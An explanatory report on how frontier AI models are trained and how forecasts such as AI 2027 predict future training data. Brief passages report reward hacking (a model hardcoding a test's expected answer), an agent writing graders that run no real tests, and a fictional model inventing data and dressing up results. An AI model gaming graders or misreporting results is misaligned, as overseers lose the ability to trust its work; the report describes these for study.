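# Forecasts of what future frontier AI models will be trained on

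## How a frontier model is trained

A frontier AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Developers train it by running it on very large amounts of data and adjusting it as they go, so the data strongly influences what the finished model can do. Some forecasters have published detailed predictions of what that data will be. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best known. It describes a leading company in January 2027 training its model on synthetic text and recordings of people doing long tasks, with almost uninterrupted reinforcement learning. To check such a prediction, readers need to know something about the stages of training, what goes into each, and how much outsiders can see.

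### Tokens, weights and FLOP

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report of the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is one of the fullest public accounts of the process. It covers six open models, and the team released pretraining data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models.

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The larger K2-Horizon models share a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. Common words usually take one token, and rare words take several. Long numbers break into groups of at most three digits, so "2027" takes at least two tokens.

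The weights are the numbers the model uses to predict the next token from those it has read so far. They start out random, and training consists of changing them. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion weights but uses only about 23 billion at a time, because its designers divided much of the network into blocks and a small routing component picks a few blocks for each token.

Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common approximation is six FLOP per active weight per training token, with two to compute the prediction and four to work out how the weight should change. The largest K2-Horizon model has 23.6 billion active weights and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

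### The stages in order

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the compute in this family. The model receives a stretch of text and, at every position, assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if p is 1, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. The training software then calculates which direction to adjust each weight to lower the average loss, and adjusts the weights slightly. *K2-Horizon* reports 450,000 of these steps for the largest model, with about 34 million tokens in each. The training data was web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and other models had written a large part of it.

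In the next stage, which most developers now call mid-training, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data and much longer documents. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage and raised the length of text the model handles at once from 8,000 tokens in pretraining to 512,000. The team also added agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a model using tools to complete a task.

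Companies publish little about how they put this stage together, as Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) complain in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. Their own recipe, from the chip maker Nvidia, is one of the exceptions. About 41% of its tokens come from proposed code changes and the problem reports behind them, 20% from whole code repositories and 10% from agent trajectories. Another 20% repeats pretraining data, a share the team chose so that the model would gain new skills without losing old ones. One experiment compared a model that had no mid-training with versions that had 100 billion tokens of it, and all of them then went through the same imitation stage. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the score was 55.9% without mid-training, 57.1% with mid-training on everything except the trajectories, and 59.6% with the full blend.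 The order was the same on a second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. On a third, which they describe as noisy, the version trained without trajectories did worse than the one with no mid-training. The differences are small, but they suggest that trajectories can supply much of the gain even as a modest share of the data.

Everything after this is post-training, which has two main methods. The first, imitation or supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. The loss usually covers only the model's side of each example. Singhal and colleagues leave tool outputs out of the loss because they found that training the model to predict them hurt later results. The examples can come from people, but *K2-Horizon* relies heavily on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger or more expensive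 one. The teacher models included Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from two Chinese companies. Imitation training for the largest model used about 330 billion tokens.

In reinforcement learning (RL) there is no example to copy. The model attempts a task, a grader turns the result into a number, the reward, and the software adjusts the weights towards the behaviour that earned more. A simple version of the rule is

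change in weights ∝ (R − R̄) × ∇ log p(attempt)

where R is the reward for one attempt, R̄ is the average over several attempts at the same task, and the last term is the direction that would make this attempt more likely. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the rule pushes the model towards each success with a strength of 0.75 and away from each failure with a strength of 0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Tasks for RL therefore have to be ones the model sometimes solves and sometimes does not, and the K2 Team's process for making tool-use tasks discards those that no attempt can solve.

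The standard order is imitation first and RL second, but the K2 Team reversed it for the largest K2-Horizon model. The team trained five separate copies by RL, each on one area (search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance), merged their weights into one model, and only then used imitation to fill the gaps that testing had revealed. For the smallest model, it alternated RL on mathematics with RL on code. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another open-weight model, also describes RL on long-horizon tasks, with an asynchronous method for learning from long interactions. The same methods thus recur across 2026 models, but their order varies. The boundary between mid-training and post-training is also loose, and the K2 Team does not separate the data for the two. For a forecast about training data, the kind of data matters more than the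 stage in which it is used.

### One bug in four forms

The same piece of work can enter training in different ways. For example, a program splits search results into pages of ten but rounds the number of pages down. Given 21 results, it reports two pages instead of three and fails a test, and the fix is to change one line.

The first form is text found on the web. A programmer fixes the line and submits the change on GitHub, a site that hosts code, as a pull request, which colleagues review before accepting. The page holds a short description, perhaps a comment or two, and the line before and after the change. The AI developer gets the page from a crawler or a public archive, though the programmer never had AI training in mind. The model learns from it what such bugs and repairs look like, but it cannot learn how the programmer found the fault, because the pull request leaves that out. The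 K2 Team tried to fill in the missing reasoning by showing about 21 million pull requests to a language model and having it write invented reasoning around the real code. This produced 14.6 million documents with 181 billion tokens.

In the second form, called rejection sampling, the model supplies the solution. The developer gives it the broken program, lets it try, for example, eight times, runs the test after each attempt, and trains the model to imitate the attempts that pass. Nobody has to write a solution, but someone or something has to write the test, and harder bugs take more attempts per successful solution. The model learns to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If a stronger model makes the attempts, the procedure is also distillation, and the model being trained can learn repairs it would never have found itself.

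Not every developer requires solutions to pass a test before training on them. *K2-Horizon* includes 2.3 million unverified coding trajectories from a teacher model, Qwen3.5. The team believes, without presenting measurements, that even a failed attempt shows useful habits such as exploring the program, planning and recovering from errors. It used all the trajectories for most of training and repeated the correct ones at the end. Imitation can also teach unintended habits. In all of these trajectories the program was in a folder named /workspace, and the trained model kept looking there when the program was elsewhere. On tasks that did not state the location, it used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team varied the location in later training.

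The third form is a recording of an engineer at work. She runs the test, reads the error, suspects the code that fetches the results, rules it out, and then finds that the rounding is the cause. Software logs each command and edit, and she may add a note explaining why she made it. The model learns to produce each step given all the steps before it, including her wrong guess and how she ruled it out, which the pull request does not preserve. Each recording requires a skilled person to spend the time and agree to be recorded.

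The fourth form is an RL environment, which consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a grader. The model gets the broken program, an instruction to make the page count correct, and a sandbox, a sealed-off computer in which it can run commands. It may solve the problem in any way, and the grader returns 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they do not. The model learns from its own attempts, including the failures. The K2 Team had an AI agent build such environments out of pull requests and accepted one only if its tests failed on the original program and passed with the programmer's repair. This check was too weak. In early runs the agent often wrote graders that ran no real tests, so the team had to add further checks. About 64,000 environments passed validation, of which 38,000 were good enough to use.

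The same collection of pull requests produced 14.6 million documents, compared with those 38,000 environments. The two figures don't reflect equal effort, because the team used only a balanced sample for the environments. Still, they show that the supply of pull requests can run out sooner for some uses than for others.

| Form | Source of supply | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text found on the web | People who published it for their own reasons | Collecting and filtering | How much people have written |
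| Model's solution that passed the test | A model and a test | Computing, including failed attempts | Problems the model can sometimes solve and a test can check |
| Recording of an engineer | Skilled people | Their time | Hours available, and consent |
| RL environment | Engineers or AI agents who build tasks and graders | Construction, then computing for attempts | Graders that are hard to fool, at the right difficulty |

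A forecast of "more data" is therefore too vague to be very useful, because different kinds of data have different limits. A company that runs short of web text can still buy engineers' time, and cheap computing does not produce a trustworthy grader. The best mix of data may also change with scale. The K2 Team compared candidate pretraining mixes by training small models of 1.5 billion weights. The mix richest in instruction-style examples averaged 40.5 over 13 benchmarks, against 36.6 for the mix richest in web text. When the team extrapolated to a model of 31 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, the order reversed, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the other. The team adopted the web-heavy mix. However, the reversal is itself a forecast, for a token count about 340 times the largest in the small runs.

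### What developers disclose

The companies at the frontier publish far less than the K2 Team. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages, nearly all about tests of the finished model. It describes the training data in a few sentences, as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models. It mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining but gives no amounts.

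Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examines the resulting summaries. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company used synthetic text, private datasets from third parties, and chats and coding sessions from users who allow it. Anthropic may also add data from its employees' use of unreleased models. The coding sessions are the closest thing in the document to recordings of an engineer, although they show a person directing a model rather than working alone. For RL, the summary mentions prompts and preference data but not environments or graders. It doesn't give the share of each kind of data. For the amount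 of text, Anthropic ticked the highest of three boxes, "more than 10 trillion tokens", so the corpus could be 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

These summaries are hard to find, Anthropic's included. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, assessed 39 of them and counted 20 as missing. The lab's list of models without a discoverable summary, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some of their summaries may exist on pages the lab didn't come across, since it found others only by accident. California also has a disclosure law, but the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions, according to *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), from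 the trade news outlet PYMNTS. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), from the advocacy group Open Future, had made the same complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.

Developers were becoming less open up to the end of 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers annually, put the average at 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found companies least open about training data and training compute. Part of the drop may be because the index added new questions and companies that year. Openness also varied widely between companies. IBM scored 95, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, while the lowest group averaged about 15.

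Forecasts of the mix at the leading companies therefore rely on inference, most naturally from open-weight models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts these models only roughly three to six months behind the leaders on the most demanding agent benchmarks. But their recipes may differ from those of the leaders. The K2 Team could take its hardest examples from strong models that other developers had already built. A company with the best available model has no stronger model to copy, so it has to get such examples from people, from checked attempts by its own models, or from RL.

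## What the scenarios say future models will be trained on

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 and releases it in early 2026. By January 2027 it is post-training the successor, Agent-2, and by March it has Agent-3. Most of the predictions about training data are in one paragraph dated January 2027 and a few more dated March 2027. *AI 2027* gives no separate probabilities for them, and most could turn out right or wrong independently, so readers have to check each one separately.

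### January 2027: Agent-2

In AI 2027, OpenBrain produces "copious amounts" of synthetic data, evaluates it, and filters it for quality before training Agent-2 on it. AI 2027's example of filtering is rejection sampling, which DeepSeek had already used for R1 and Meta for Llama 3.1. The prediction is about emphasis, with the focus on high-quality data "more than ever". AI 2027 doesn't give a token count for the synthetic data or its share of the total. A company that makes and filters a lot of synthetic data would satisfy a loose reading of the prediction, but a stricter reading would also require such data to matter more than it did for earlier models.

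The paragraph covers only post-training. It doesn't specify what Agent-2 read during pretraining, and it doesn't mention the related practice of rewriting web text on a huge scale for pretraining. A note to the late-2025 part of the story gives two examples of how OpenBrain uses synthetic data. If a model is much better at Python than at obscure programming languages, OpenBrain generates data in those languages, provided it sees value in them. It also designs a curriculum to teach the model to use Slack, a workplace messaging program. In both cases the company makes data to fix a weakness it has found, rather than to replace web text that has run out.

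OpenBrain also pays "billions of dollars" to people who record themselves solving long-horizon tasks, about $4 billion a year according to a footnote. This is the only ingredient with a price. The forecast is about one company's spending, so an industry total of that size would not be enough to confirm it. It also covers only recordings, while news reports may combine these with other work AI companies pay people for, such as rating answers or building RL environments. The recorded tasks have to take a skilled person hours or days, so a ten-minute recording of somebody booking a flight would not count. The scenario does not list the occupations involved.

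AI 2027 next predicts that in January 2027 OpenBrain will be training Agent-2 "almost continuously" by RL on a growing collection of difficult tasks, including many video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Games and coding challenges are fairly easy to score, because a game usually keeps its own score and a programmer can write tests for code. Research is harder to grade. A later passage describes the research environments OpenBrain had used until then, in which the model received some chips and instructions for experiments, wrote and ran the code, and was scored as if it were a machine-learning engineer. The "research tasks" of January 2027 therefore seem to be mostly experiments that somebody else has specified. AI 2027 calls the ability to decide which experiments are worth running "research taste". It puts Agent-2 at only the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists in research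 taste, but almost level with the best human experts in engineering.

The scenario does not explain in that paragraph why a company that wants to automate AI research would train its models on video games. Earlier in the story, however, Agent-1 is bad at even simple long-horizon tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before. Games would be a cheap way to practise long sequences of dependent decisions. A company that ran RL on code and research but ignored games would still match most of this prediction. The phrase "almost continuously" is vaguer. It clearly rules out a short RL phase with a fixed end, but it doesn't specify how much of the company's computing power RL uses.

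AI 2027 predicts that Agent-2 never really finishes training. OpenBrain updates the weights every day, and each new version has trained on data that the previous version generated the day before. AI 2027 calls this effectively "online learning". The prediction covers both how often the model is updated and where its training data comes from. A company could match only the frequency, by updating its model every night on customers' conversations, or only the data source, by training on the model's own output but producing a new version every two months.

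AI 2027 also makes a milder prediction for late 2025. OpenBrain frequently updates Agent-1 with additional data, or partly retrains it to patch weaknesses, so "finishes training" is already a bit of a misnomer. Daily updates come in 2027 with Agent-2, which OpenBrain keeps from the public because of its dangerous abilities and because it wants to concentrate on internal research. The prediction of daily updates could therefore be true even if every product on sale kept the same weights for months, and outsiders would need information from inside a company to confirm it.

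### March 2027: Agent-2 helps to train Agent-3

Two months later, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies work day and night writing synthetic training data, and another two update the weights. Taken literally, this means OpenBrain uses more computing power to produce training data than to train on it. The number of data centres is only a rough guide, and a separate supplement on compute has more careful estimates.

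As the leader, OpenBrain has no stronger model to copy. The authors' answer is iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, which turns a model's expensive answers into training for a better model. In their notation, M₀ is the current model and Amp(M₀) is the same model with far more computing behind each answer. The procedure has two steps:

1. Amplification. The company lets M₀ think for longer, use tools, consult other AIs or make many attempts in parallel. It evaluates the results just as intensively and keeps the best.
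2. Distillation. The company trains a new model, M₁, to get the same results faster and with less computing.

It then starts again from M₁:

M₀ → Amp(M₀) → M₁ → Amp(M₁) → M₂ → …

Suppose M₀ repairs a certain bug in one attempt out of four. If the company gives it eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, and a test that never errs can identify the successful ones. The goal of distillation is a model that succeeds about 90% of the time on its first attempt. Further rounds on the same bug would gain little, so the company moves to harder bugs that the improved model can now sometimes fix. In practice, the gain is smaller because the attempts are not fully independent, and a model may make the same mistake in all eight.

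The amplification step produces research attempts labelled as successes or failures. In the distillation step, OpenBrain trains the model on these attempts using a form of RL, instead of plain imitation, to make it internalise the better reasoning.

The scenario describes IDA as an existing method. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, used search and games against itself for amplification and RL for distillation. Early versions of IDA had also worked for years in mathematics and coding, where attempts can be checked against a clear answer. The scenario forecasts that by early 2027 models will be good enough at judging more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, for IDA to improve them at many more tasks. Whether developers can train this way on work without an answer key is therefore a better test of the forecast than further success in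 mathematics.

In the same month, according to *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts to "churn out" high-quality training environments for Agent-3's weak skills, especially research taste and large-scale coordination. In one of them, the model works with a thousand copies of itself on research challenges, using a few hundred chips and an internet connection, and gets a higher score for more impressive progress. Impressive research has no reference answer like the programmer's repair that the K2 Team could check its graders against.

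AI 2027 makes this prediction conditional on full automation of coding, which Agent-3 achieves in the story. The scenario also shows how scoring work for impressiveness can encourage cheating. By April, Agent-3 sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting, and before its honesty training it occasionally invents data. OpenBrain continues to make progress despite this.

Two other passages in AI 2027 point to a shift of computing power from pretraining to post-training. AI 2027 expects that by April 2027 it will be worthwhile to let models reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that they pass back to themselves in place of words. Neuralese slows training on existing text because the model has to process the tokens of a sentence one at a time instead of all at once. AI 2027 expects this trade-off to improve partly because post-training will make up a larger share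 of all training. Later in 2027, when computing power limits OpenBrain's progress, the company decides against new giant training runs and continues with almost uninterrupted RL.

The detail in AI 2027 may suggest more confidence than its authors have. They call their forecast through the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest because it extends existing trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and they consider the effects much harder to predict. They think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than described. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while their median dates were somewhat later.

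Slower AI progress would delay some kinds of training material more than others. A company can pay people to record their work whether or not AI has accelerated research, and it can filter synthetic data with methods from 2024. The environments for training research taste depend much more on the rest of the scenario, since OpenBrain makes them quickly only once AI does all the coding.

### Games and bureaucracies: the 2021 forecast

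Kokotajlo wrote an earlier, shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. RL on games is already central to it. In the part for 2025, developers build a large pretrained model into a "bureaucracy", a system in which several models or copies of a model do different jobs and pass work to each other. They then train the whole system by RL to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray alliances. They also have it play with large numbers of people so that it doesn't adapt too closely to other AIs. In the part for 2026, developers train bigger models for longer on more games, which produces the first real AI assistants.

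The 2021 forecast closely resembles the account of Agent-2. In both, a pretrained model with general knowledge gains skills through RL, including RL on games. In the 2021 story, researchers also try to make the bureaucracies better at online learning. The main difference is the purpose of the RL. Diplomacy teaches persuasion and planning against opponents, while the 2025 forecast adds coding and research to games, which fits OpenBrain's aim of automating its own work. Kokotajlo offered the 2021 story as the most plausible one he could write in that much detail, and he did not give probabilities for its parts.

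### Getting past the limit of data

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. In his account, developers face a "data wall" because they have used up most of the useful text on the internet. They can get past it by combining synthetic data, RL and self-play, in which a model learns from games or exercises against copies of itself. He expects systems that can do the job of a leading AI researcher by about 2027.

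Aschenbrenner argues that this should work by analogy with a student. In pretraining, a model goes through a mathematics textbook once, putting little effort into each word. A student reads a few pages, thinks about them, discusses them with friends, and tries the exercises repeatedly until the material makes sense. If models could study this way, they might learn much more from the same book. Agent-2's training, with its repeated attempts and checks on the results, fits this picture quite well. But Aschenbrenner is describing a direction of research, and he doesn't say how much of each ingredient a company will use or how often it will update its weights. He thinks the companies will probably succeed, but that the data problem adds a lot of uncertainty in both directions. In his view, the methods were already in development and among the most valuable secrets in AI, which would make his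 forecast hard for outsiders to check.

The research institute Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion more cautiously in *AI in 2030* (2025). It extended current trends to the end of the decade and examined what could interrupt them, including a shortage of human text. Epoch judges that data from models can probably make up for that shortage. Its forecast is a conditional one about whether growth can continue, and it doesn't include a training schedule like Agent-2's.

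### A scenario in which the ingredients disappoint

All of these forecasters expect the new kinds of data to work, but *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also considers what happens if the data does not. Its five scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two possible endings. In the fast scenarios, automated research leads quickly to autonomous, general-purpose agents. In the gradual ones, progress levels off and companies turn to narrower products.

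In the scenario called "The Plateau", models in 2026 are smarter but still make basic reasoning mistakes. A data wall limits their progress, and synthetic data is costly and ineffective. In RL, agents learn to game the software that checks their work instead of mastering the task, which is called reward hacking. Suppose a grader runs a program on 21 search results and checks that it returns three pages. A model could fix the rounding, or it could add a line that returns 3 whenever there are 21 results. If both get a reward of 1, training reinforces whichever one the model happened to do, and more computing may only make the model better at cheating.

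In both "The Plateau" and the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, companies use synthetic data and RL, and some models learn to impress the grader without doing the work. In the Kokotajlo scenario, OpenBrain's graders stay good enough for training to keep improving the model, but the graders in "The Plateau" do not. Evidence that a company has bought a million environments would fit either scenario, because they differ on whether models trained in those environments also get better at work outside them. CFG presents each of its scenarios as plausible, so "The Plateau" is not its prediction.

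### AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Its proposals on training mostly concern who controls and sees the methods. One of its four principles is to publish the methods behind frontier training, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If such a rule had been in force in 2026, anyone could have compared OpenBrain's recipe with those of real companies. In replies to a critic, AI Futures Project authors add that the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Those attempts would presumably affect IDA, which they count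 among OpenBrain's major algorithmic advances in March 2027. If governments adopted the plan, some of the earlier scenario's ingredients might arrive late because of policy, and their absence would be little evidence of whether the original forecast was technically sound.

### The predictions side by side

| Scenario | Ingredient | For when | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) | RL on Diplomacy, then on more games, for "bureaucracies" of models | 2025 and 2026 | Most plausible detailed story the author could write |
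| *Situational Awareness* | Synthetic data, self-play and RL to get past the data wall | By about 2027 | Probable, with wide uncertainty; no amounts |
| *AI 2027* | Frequent updates and partial retraining | Late 2025 | In the part the authors call more grounded |
| *AI 2027* | Large amounts of filtered synthetic data | January 2027 | Part of a best-guess story; no amount |
| *AI 2027* | Billions of dollars for recordings of long-horizon tasks | January 2027 | Part of a best-guess story; about $4 billion a year |
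| *AI 2027* | Almost continuous RL on games, coding and research | January 2027 | Part of a best-guess story; no share of computing |
| *AI 2027* | Daily weight updates on the model's own data | January 2027 | Part of a best-guess story; exact about frequency |
| *AI 2027* | Three data centres producing data; IDA on subjective work | March 2027 | In the part the authors call less predictable |
| *AI 2027* | Rapid production of environments for research taste and coordination | March 2027 | Conditional on full automation of coding |
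| *AI in 2030* (2025) | Synthetic data to make up for a shortage of human text | By 2030 | Probable, if current trends continue |
| CFG, "The Plateau" | Costly, ineffective synthetic data; RL that agents learn to game | By 2026 | One of five plausible scenarios |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Publication of frontier training methods | During a delay lasting until 2040 | Recommendation, not a prediction |

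## What a scenario forecast claims and how one is made

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story of one possible future that its author considers plausible or most likely. A probability forecast instead gives the probability of one event by a deadline, such as a 30% chance that some company spends a billion dollars on recordings of people at work in 2027. A trend projection extends a measured series, so if spending on these recordings had doubled every year, it would double again. A planning scenario helps people test decisions. For example, a regulator might ask whether its privacy rules would still work if millions of people recorded their jobs, without thinking this likely. The research group Convergence Analysis defines scenario planning in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* as a group of methods for evaluating strategies under uncertainty, and recommends it as a complement to forecasting.

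A scenario forecast would describe the company's spending on recordings along with its causes and consequences. The company pays for the recordings because its model fails at long tasks, and its next model does better at those tasks as a result. The author therefore predicts both the events and the causal links between them, usually without giving a probability for either.

### Writing one period at a time

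Kokotajlo described his method in *What 2026 looks like*, the scenario he wrote in 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, conditioned on it, wrote a history of 2023, and continued in the same way. To condition on a year is to treat its events as having happened. In terms of probability,

P(story) = P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × P(2024 | 2022 and 2023) × …

where the vertical bar means "given". Kokotajlo didn't calculate these numbers. At each step he asked himself what would really happen next, whereas most authors of fiction, he argues, start with an ending and arrange the story to reach it. He admits that he had to make up a lot to get enough detail, and that he sometimes kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly.

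*AI 2027* used the same method, with a restart added. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told Filan in the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Starting again lets authors correct an early period if its consequences turn out to be strange.

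Readers can easily miss those consequences. Kokotajlo ended his 2021 story, *What 2026 looks like*, at 2026 because AI took over the world in his unfinished draft of 2027, which he found hard to write about. In a later comment on the story, he says he thinks many readers who expected AGI to be more than 20 years away found it about right because they hadn't noticed how little time the events of 2026 would leave before AGI.

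Lifland told Filan that always writing the most likely next event also leaves surprises out of a scenario. If there is a 3% chance each month of something very surprising, the most likely outcome in any month is that nothing surprising happens. Over two years, however, the chance of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A new training method that makes the current ones obsolete could be one. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have had more such events, although each would have given critics something unlikely to point to.

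### The most likely year and the median year

The mode of a forecast is the single most likely value. The median is the point with a 50% chance on either side. For dates of AI milestones the median is often later, because a milestone can come decades late but cannot come decades early. Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of AGI:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
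|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| Later or never | 37% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. Somebody with this forecast could call 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive while thinking there was a 70% chance that it would not arrive by the end of 2027.

*AI 2027* has AGI arriving in 2027, which its team considered the most likely year. But when it was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began and moved only in February 2025. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, admits in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the date partly because it would have been annoying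 to change. He suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of things going at least that fast.

Confusing the mode with the median can make a forecaster's change of mind look much larger than it was. By January 2026 Lifland's median was the start of 2035. That looks like a delay of about eight years from the 2027 in the title, but his median had moved by only about three and a half. Kokotajlo's had moved to December 2030. AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers compared the old mode with newer medians, and that some presented results from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines have since shortened slightly.

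These modes and medians are for AGI, and the authors published none for the kinds of training data in the story. If AGI came later than in the story, which Kokotajlo thought more likely than not, some of the training methods would probably come later too. So a method that arrived in 2028, a year later than in the story, wouldn't necessarily surprise the authors.

A whole story has no median, because possible stories can't all be ordered on a single scale. Kokotajlo nevertheless first posted his 2021 scenario under the title *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*.

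### Five claims at once

The paragraph about January 2027 contains at least five claims: filtered synthetic data, paid recordings, almost continuous RL, daily weight updates, and training on the previous version's output. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, so that learning about one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

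or about a third. An author can be fairly confident of every sentence in a paragraph and still expect the paragraph to contain a mistake. On average, though, four of the five claims will be true, which is why it makes sense to score them one at a time.

In practice the claims are not independent. Suppose AI research has an equal chance of going fast or slowly. If it goes fast, each claim has a 95% chance, and if it goes slowly, each has 65%. Each claim still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now

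½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.44.

If the claims all had to be true or false together, the figure would be 80%. Correlation also means that learning one claim is false lowers the chance of each of the others, from 80% to about 69% in the fast-or-slow example.

Some claims may make others less likely to come true. For example, if synthetic data worked very well, a company might see less reason to spend billions on recordings.

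Lifland gave Filan an example of correlated claims. If AI automates all coding soon, that suggests the automation needed relatively little computing power and few new ideas. The step from automated coding to superintelligence would then probably need less of both too, so an early start and fast progress afterwards tend to go together. Other details are unlikely however the rest of the scenario turns out. The authors had to choose specific goals for their fictional AIs, and Lifland recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, though any other specific choice would also have been unlikely.

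### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, but it can make it more convincing. Compare two predictions:

- A leading company will spend billions of dollars on training data in 2027.
- A leading company whose models keep failing at long tasks will spend billions of dollars in 2027 on recordings of experts at work.

The second cannot be more likely than the first, because the first is true whenever the second is. The second may still seem more likely because it includes a reason. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and a long scenario gives readers many chances to make it. Lifland told Filan that AI feels more pressing or real to people in a scenario than in an abstract argument. That helps an author reach the public, but the feeling doesn't come from extra evidence.

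The reception of *AI 2027* partly supports the objection. The authors had stated their uncertainty several times, and they wrote two endings partly to avoid looking too sure of one. In November 2025 they added the note about their most likely year and their medians, but some later news articles still implied that they had been confident about 2027. Detail can also make a scenario less convincing. Clara Collier, interviewing Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), told him that it felt like science fiction to many readers, and in places to her, and that they wondered why they should trust it.

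Kokotajlo accepts that a complete story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific predictions, and he told Collier that he encourages everybody to make ordinary probability forecasts too. He defends scenarios because people learn things by writing them. An author may find that an idea that sounds reasonable has plot holes nobody can fix, or that every step of one that sounds crazy makes sense. For example, he began to wonder what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings only when he was writing about 2026 and reached a point where hundreds of millions of people were talking to them. He thinks hardly anyone was asking that in 2021. Lifland describes a similar experience with the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. He says the team tried for some time to write a version in which humanity had longer to make AI safe, but they couldn't find international politics that seemed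 realistic.

This is a good reason to write scenarios, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The author checks the story for plot holes, and readers see it only after most of them have been repaired or hidden. Writing also doesn't expose every gap. In the 2021 story, AI companions learn to play video games with their users. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had not considered the cost of processing a game's images, or how little extra revenue the feature would bring. A rough calculation would have revealed the problem sooner than more narrative detail.

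One way to limit the effect on readers is to ask them for probabilities as they read. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a workshop where participants wrote scenarios in five stages, ending with superintelligence, and then discussed them in groups of three. They had to give their own median date for superintelligence, assuming someone else's scenario had come true up to a certain stage. A reader can then find the early stages plausible without accepting the ending.

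### What goes into the story

*AI 2027* lists trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, and earlier forecasting successes as its inputs. Some of these are much more useful than others for predicting training data.

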